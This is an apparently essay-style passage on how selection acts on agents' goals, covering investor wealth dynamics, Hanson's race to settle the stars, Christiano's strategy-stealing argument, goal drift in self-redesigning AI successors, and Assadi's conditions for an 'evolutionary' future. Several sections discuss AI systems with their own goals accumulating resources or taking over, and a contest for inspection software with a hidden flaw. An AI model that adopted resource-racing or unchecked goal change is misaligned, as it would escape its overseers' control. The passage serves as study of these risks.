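Accurate traders win because they can bet against the others, so the result can fail when no asset lets them make that bet. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders can buy only one asset. The first knows that it will double her money, and the second believes it will triple his. Given the example's payoff functions, this belief leads him to save three-eighths of his wealth each period, while she saves a quarter of hers. Both receive the true return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by a factor of 1.5 each period. She starts with half of their combined wealth and has less than 2% of it ten periods later.

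His mistake makes him rich by making him save more than he would if he knew the truth. If the traders could bet on the return directly, he would lose that money to her. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but restrictions on what people can trade are common in real markets. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, limited how much households could borrow against collateral and found numerically that those with inaccurate expectations survived. For AI systems, the example suggests that an agent that overrates the future value of resources could outgrow a better-informed one, as long as nobody can profit from its error.

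Even in complete markets, the result depends on how much traders dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. The standard model uses one number, γ, for both, while recursive preferences separate them. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) proves that when the two are separated, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones, or even take over, for broad ranges of plausible preferences.

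Optimism about growth affects wealth in three ways. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and so earns a higher return on average. His wealth also swings more, which slows its typical growth. And because he expects high returns, he saves more if he is flexible about when he consumes, or less if he isn't. The three effects always add up to the difference in errors from the survival index under standard preferences, but they don't have to under recursive preferences.

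QuantEcon's lecture gives figures for a market where an accurate trader competes with an optimist who overestimates growth by a quarter of its volatility. Both traders are fairly flexible about when they consume, with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of about 1.5.

| Aversion to risk | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either trader may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader takes over |
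| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

Strong aversion to risk among all investors helps the optimist. It raises the reward for bearing risk, and he collects more of that reward because he holds more of the risky asset. So the 2006 theorem doesn't carry over to every population of sensible investors, and which traits win depends on the preferences they share.

### Rules and force

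The traders in these models also keep whatever they win, because the models include no taxes, theft or death. Each trader's wealth passes intact from one period to the next, and the trader's beliefs and patience stay the same, so heredity is perfect in Lewontin's terms.

Over a generation of 30 years, a trader with a discount factor of 0.96 grows 37% richer relative to one with a discount factor of 0.95. But if her heirs are no more patient than anyone else, the lead they inherit no longer tends to grow. A foundation with a strict charter could stay patient for much longer, and so could an AI agent whose owners copy it exactly.

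Governments can cancel the advantage of patience with a tax. With logarithmic utility, taxing the more patient trader about 1.04% of wealth per period offsets the advantage of a discount factor of 0.96 over one of 0.95, if the government doesn't give the money to either trader. Taxing both traders at the same rate would leave the ratio of their wealth unchanged, much as developers keep their relative positions when they all reset their acquisitive agents at the same rate. A tax that applies only above a certain share of total wealth would let patient traders grow to about that share and then hold them there, whatever their goals were.

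Theft is a more serious problem for the theory. Without it, the trader with the higher discount factor would lead by 35,000 to 1 after 1,000 periods. But if she has a 1% chance each period of losing everything to somebody stronger, her chance of lasting 100 periods is only 37%, and her chance of lasting 1,000 is about one in 23,000. She could pay for protection, but if it costs more than 1.04% of her wealth each period and her less patient rival needs none, she will fall behind him. Selection would then favour whoever can guard wealth or seize it, and a trader whose goals rule out theft would be at a disadvantage.

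## Settlers with different values competing over the very long run

The strongest claim that selection narrows final goals is about settlers who have left for other stars. Governments on Earth can tax away an investor's advantage, but nobody could easily tax these settlers. Given enough time and empty space, those who put the most resources into expansion should end up holding the most, and those who also put resources into art or leisure should dwindle.

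### Hanson's race for unclaimed stars

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models this race, in which selection happens at the frontier and rewards speed. Some astronomers had already reached the opposite conclusion by considering how selection acts on civilisations at home. Michael Papagiannis thought that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their home systems. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they settled much of the galaxy.

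In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows a colony there and launches more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce claims to empty stars against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If a colony gathers resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the flight, then the colony founds an average of

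**G = R / (C · A)**

new colonies. At the very front, *G* can't stay above 1. If it did, some descendants could launch a little sooner or fly a little further, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of everyone else. The front therefore moves at the highest speed at which each colony just replaces itself, which leaves no resources for any other purpose.

Suppose a frontier colony takes 100 years to build 1,024 seeds. The seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail in every light year, so on average one survives a flight of 10 light years. Each generation takes 200 years, and the colony's descendants advance at 5% of the speed of light. A rival that keeps half its resources for something it enjoys launches 512 seeds, and on average one survives 9 light years. Its generations take 190 years, so it advances at about 4.7% of the speed of light. When the faster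 settlers have covered 1,000 light years, the rival has covered about 950. Using half its resources for other things slows the rival by only 5%, but the faster settlers reach nearly every star before it does.

Hanson expects frontier colonists to come to value mainly whatever keeps them at the front. Some will fall behind by chance, and if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The front could therefore leave behind plenty of matter and starlight that didn't support fast enough growth.

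These leftovers matter for the claim about final goals, because the front may belong entirely to settlers who care only about speed while much of what remains behind it goes to others. The slower rival in the example would reach about 85% (0.95 cubed) of the volume that the front had crossed, and could settle whatever the front had ignored. Hanson admits that slower waves of settlers with different preferences are perhaps the most serious omission from his model.

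Hanson's conclusion also assumes that colonists inherit values that differ or mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the wave has travelled long enough for the fastest to take the lead. In *The Great Filter*, the expected losers are colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate, but colonists can travel fast and replicate for many reasons.

### What a small indulgence costs

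Suppose one settler reinvests all its gains and grows 10% a period. Another spends 1% of its gains on things it values for their own sake, so it grows 9.9%. After 1,000 periods the first has about 2.5 times as much as the second, and after 10,000 it has nearly 9,000 times as much. A third settler that has the same tastes as the second but postpones all its spending doesn't fall behind.

Spending along the way serves the second settler poorly even by its own standards, unless it cares a lot about when things happen. Over 1,000 periods its spending adds up to about 1% of its final wealth. If it had waited, it would have finished with 2.5 times as much to spend.

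But nobody could sustain this growth for 10,000 periods. At 10% a period, one tonne of machinery would outweigh the Milky Way in fewer than 1,000. Settlers can't spread faster than light, so the volume within their reach grows at most with the cube of time, and the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. If growth stopped after 1,000 periods, the indulgent settler would still hold 29% of the total, down from 50% at the start.

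Selection also needs many generations to act on. According to *Space races*, settlers in Hanson's model go through many because they make short hops, whereas long-range colonisation needs few. A lineage that crosses 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years goes through 10,000 generations, but a probe that makes the journey in one flight goes through only one, so differences in values have almost no chance to affect how many descendants it leaves.

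### Copying the winning strategy

The settler that postpones its spending is an example of a general reply to Hanson. Patient agents with any final goal can copy whatever strategy wins, then use the winnings for their own purposes.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a world where an AI system with its own goals controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI system does, then by symmetry each should end up with the same influence, and people should keep 99% of the influence over the future. The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, assumes that for any strategy the AI system could use to shape the distant future, people with equal resources have an equivalent one.

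The name comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move, since an extra mark never hurts in that game, and then use the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

For settlers, the copied strategy is to expand at full speed until there is nothing left to claim. Settlers who want a galaxy full of happy people can race as hard as settlers who want only to spread, and create the happy people afterwards. A seed must already carry designs for engines, factories and more seeds, so the few extra instructions for this would add little weight. If they slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years, a smaller effect than differences in dust along the way.

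The same reply applies to a darker scenario in Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, where competition changes digital minds until they lose whatever no longer helps them, as the ancestors of whales lost their feet. In an extreme case taken from Bostrom, they lose conscious experience because it has no economic use. But an unconscious settler with reliable instructions to create conscious beings later would be at no competitive disadvantage.

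### Better reasoning, less selection on goals

This reply to Hanson relies on settlers reasoning instrumentally. A settler that loves art works out that expanding now means more art later, just as Omohundro's robot works out that it can't play chess if somebody switches it off. Selection and instrumental reasoning are therefore both grounds for expecting systems that seek survival and resources, but they have opposite effects on the range of final goals. The better agents reason, the more alike they behave and the less selection narrows what they ultimately want.

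Suppose that settlers who love growth for its own sake and settlers who love art begin with equal resources. Growth lovers always grow 10% a period. Art lovers do too if they see the point of waiting, and otherwise they grow 9.9%. Their share of all resources then depends on how many of them saw the point at the start:

| Art lovers who postpone | Art lovers' share after 1,000 periods | After 5,000 periods |
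|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 1% |
| One in ten | 32% | 10% |
| Half | 41% | 34% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

If no art lovers postpone, selection nearly eliminates a final goal, as Hanson feared. If they all do, every settler expands as fast as it can, even though there are no differences for selection to act on. If half of them postpone, selection removes the impatience but leaves most of the goal: the love of art survives with a third of all resources, and after 5,000 periods 99% of those resources belong to art lovers who wait.

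Like the agents with ten different goals, the settlers in these cases would behave alike by the end of the race. The difference appears only once expansion stops, when half of everything becomes art in one case and almost nothing does in another.

This doesn't require settlers to reason perfectly, but they do have to know when to stop growing. If one settler stops ten periods too early, one that carries on ends up with 2.6 times as much. That is a slightly bigger loss than spending 1% of gains every period for 1,000 periods. A settler that values expansion for its own sake won't stop early. So if nobody knows when the race will end, selection can still favour valuing growth for its own sake over other goals, even among settlers who all understand the case for waiting.

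### Values that forbid the winning methods

Some goals can't be served by copying the winner, however well an agent reasons.

A settler that refuses to lie or to seize an inhabited system can't copy a rival that wins by doing both. It may know exactly what it will lose by refusing and still refuse, because it objects to doing these things itself, whatever good might come of them later. Hendrycks made a similar point about companies whose agents must not break the law. If the fastest way to build colonies involves miserable workers, a settler that cares about suffering has to weigh their misery against speed, while its rivals can ignore it.

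Other values put settlers at a disadvantage by giving them something fragile to defend. If settlers want to protect human beings living on Earth, rivals with nothing so fragile to protect can threaten those people. Settlers whose goals can't wait are also at a disadvantage, just as impatient investors were.

Careful settlers may also start late. A civilisation that spends 1,000 years deciding what it values before launching its first seeds begins 50 light years behind a front that moves at 5% of the speed of light. It may have excellent reasons to wait, since mistakes would be hard to correct after launch. But if the front has already passed, other settlers will have taken many of the stars it was considering.

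The hardest rival to copy is one that wants only to expand. Other settlers would burn a star's resources only if that won them more than one star's worth of new territory. Late in the race, when little open space remains, burning 100 stars might win only 50, so settlers who want to use their stars would stop. The rival that wants only to expand would continue, ending up with fewer stars but taking 50 that the others would otherwise have settled.

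A settler that wants art and one that wants paperclips would both prefer not to burn their stars, so each has a reason to agree to a slower race. The pure expander has no such reason, because it wants the race itself. An agreement among the others would even help it, since they would slow down while it didn't. Negotiation alone won't solve this problem, which differs from the waste Hanson describes among settlers who want something from their stars.

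Still, a pure expander has to exist before it can win. Sending the first seeds would take an enormous effort, and it isn't obvious that people would fund a plan to fill the universe with things that only spread. Settlers who expect something in return, such as knowledge, safety or descendants like themselves, seem more likely to find backers. If the first settlers are all of this kind, selection can produce pure expanders only if values change along the way.

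### Successors with different goals

The postponed art will exist only if the settlers at the end of the race still want it. Digital systems have a good chance of keeping that goal, since computers copy files almost perfectly, and Assadi points out that people might reset AI systems to an earlier state if their goals had drifted. In Price's terms, copying would then do little to change the average goal.

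But exact copies aren't enough if settlers redesign themselves as they go. An agent that cares what its successors want has to check the goals of each cleverer successor it builds, while an agent that doesn't care can skip the check. Suppose checking uses up 1% of gains, so careful settlers grow 9.9% a period while careless ones grow 10%. If fewer than about one in 1,100 careless successors lose the original goal each period, careless settlers spread that goal faster than careful ones do. If more of them lose it, careful settlers preserve the goal better, but careless ones still come to hold most of the resources, with a growing mixture of goals.

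Carelessness also brings back the variation that was harmless under the reply to Hanson. Some of the new goals may include a love of expansion or a rule against waiting, and selection can act on these differences. A lineage that begins with perfect reasoners who love art could end up dominated by pure expanders that nobody designed.

It is unclear how hard the check would be. If an AI system had a separate component that held its goals, it could improve the rest and leave that component alone. No one has identified such a component in today's systems, and a part labelled "goals" would not guarantee anything about behaviour. Human history suggests that strictly preserving values also has disadvantages, since the most powerful societies have not been those that tried hardest to keep their members' beliefs unchanged. But human societies couldn't inspect or restore anyone's mind, so they are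 a weak guide to what future AI systems could do.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most would probably not have chosen to give up hunting and gathering.

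He finds it hard to see how the world could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. Any of these would make it possible for people to choose the future, but wouldn't guarantee that they do, or that they choose well.

A world government could ban practices that give a competitive edge. Assadi notes that the largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to animal societies and from bands of hunters to superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did so for a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left for life on Earth.

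Such a government could arise through conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar surge could raise a country's share from 15% today to 95%. But several countries might surge at once and leave the balance of power unchanged. A government strong enough to stop all unwanted competition could also impose its mistakes on everybody, and selection might continue among its departments. Assadi warns that attempts to stop competition from shaping values could increase other risks.

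Strong coordination would have the same effect without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. The fishers themselves watched for cheating and needed no outside authority. States find this harder because they hide information from one another and can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Assadi mentions a proposal for "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement, but he doubts the rivals could trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead-inspection software that looked trustworthy but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

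Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if such systems resemble today's machine learning models, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains. Wealth might make agreement easier because rich agents have less to gain from a fight, but this assumes that agents value additional resources less as they get richer. Selection may favour agents whose desire for more doesn't decline, as it did among investors in a growing economy, and no bargain would satisfy a settler that wants only to expand.

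A strong advantage for defence would let people ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life while no ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may protect groups of galaxies in the same way, by cutting them off from one another. Settlers could then race first and pursue their own values once they were safe, an idea that Assadi traces to Shulman and Christiano. He is unsure whether technology will favour defence in the end, since large structures in space might be easy to hit and hard to move. He is also unsure whether people would give up consumption now for something so distant.

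A strong defence would let a slower settler keep its own stars for ever, but it would not help that settler claim a share of the empty stars that Hanson's race is for. If nobody can dislodge the first to arrive, arriving first is worth even more.

Assadi turns the conditions into a minimum probability:

**P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)**

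Someone who gives each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they would have to be almost 80% sure of each condition. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular figure, only that dismissing the possibility takes a specific set of confident beliefs. He adds that the probability should be lowered if extinction or a takeover by AI systems might come first.

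The minimum holds only if an evolutionary future is certain without the three conditions. If every settler postponed its spending and kept its goals intact, they would all race and waste resources, which none of them wanted. Yet each would still use its share for its own purposes at the end. By Assadi's definition, that future might be evolutionary in how the settlers got there but not in what they did when they arrived.

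Hanson (2008) also expects the mix of "personalities" among our descendants to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In a race to settle the stars, that era probably ends early, because nobody could easily catch a seed that left at close to the speed of light or take back the instructions it carried. So any government or treaty would have to be in force before the first launch.
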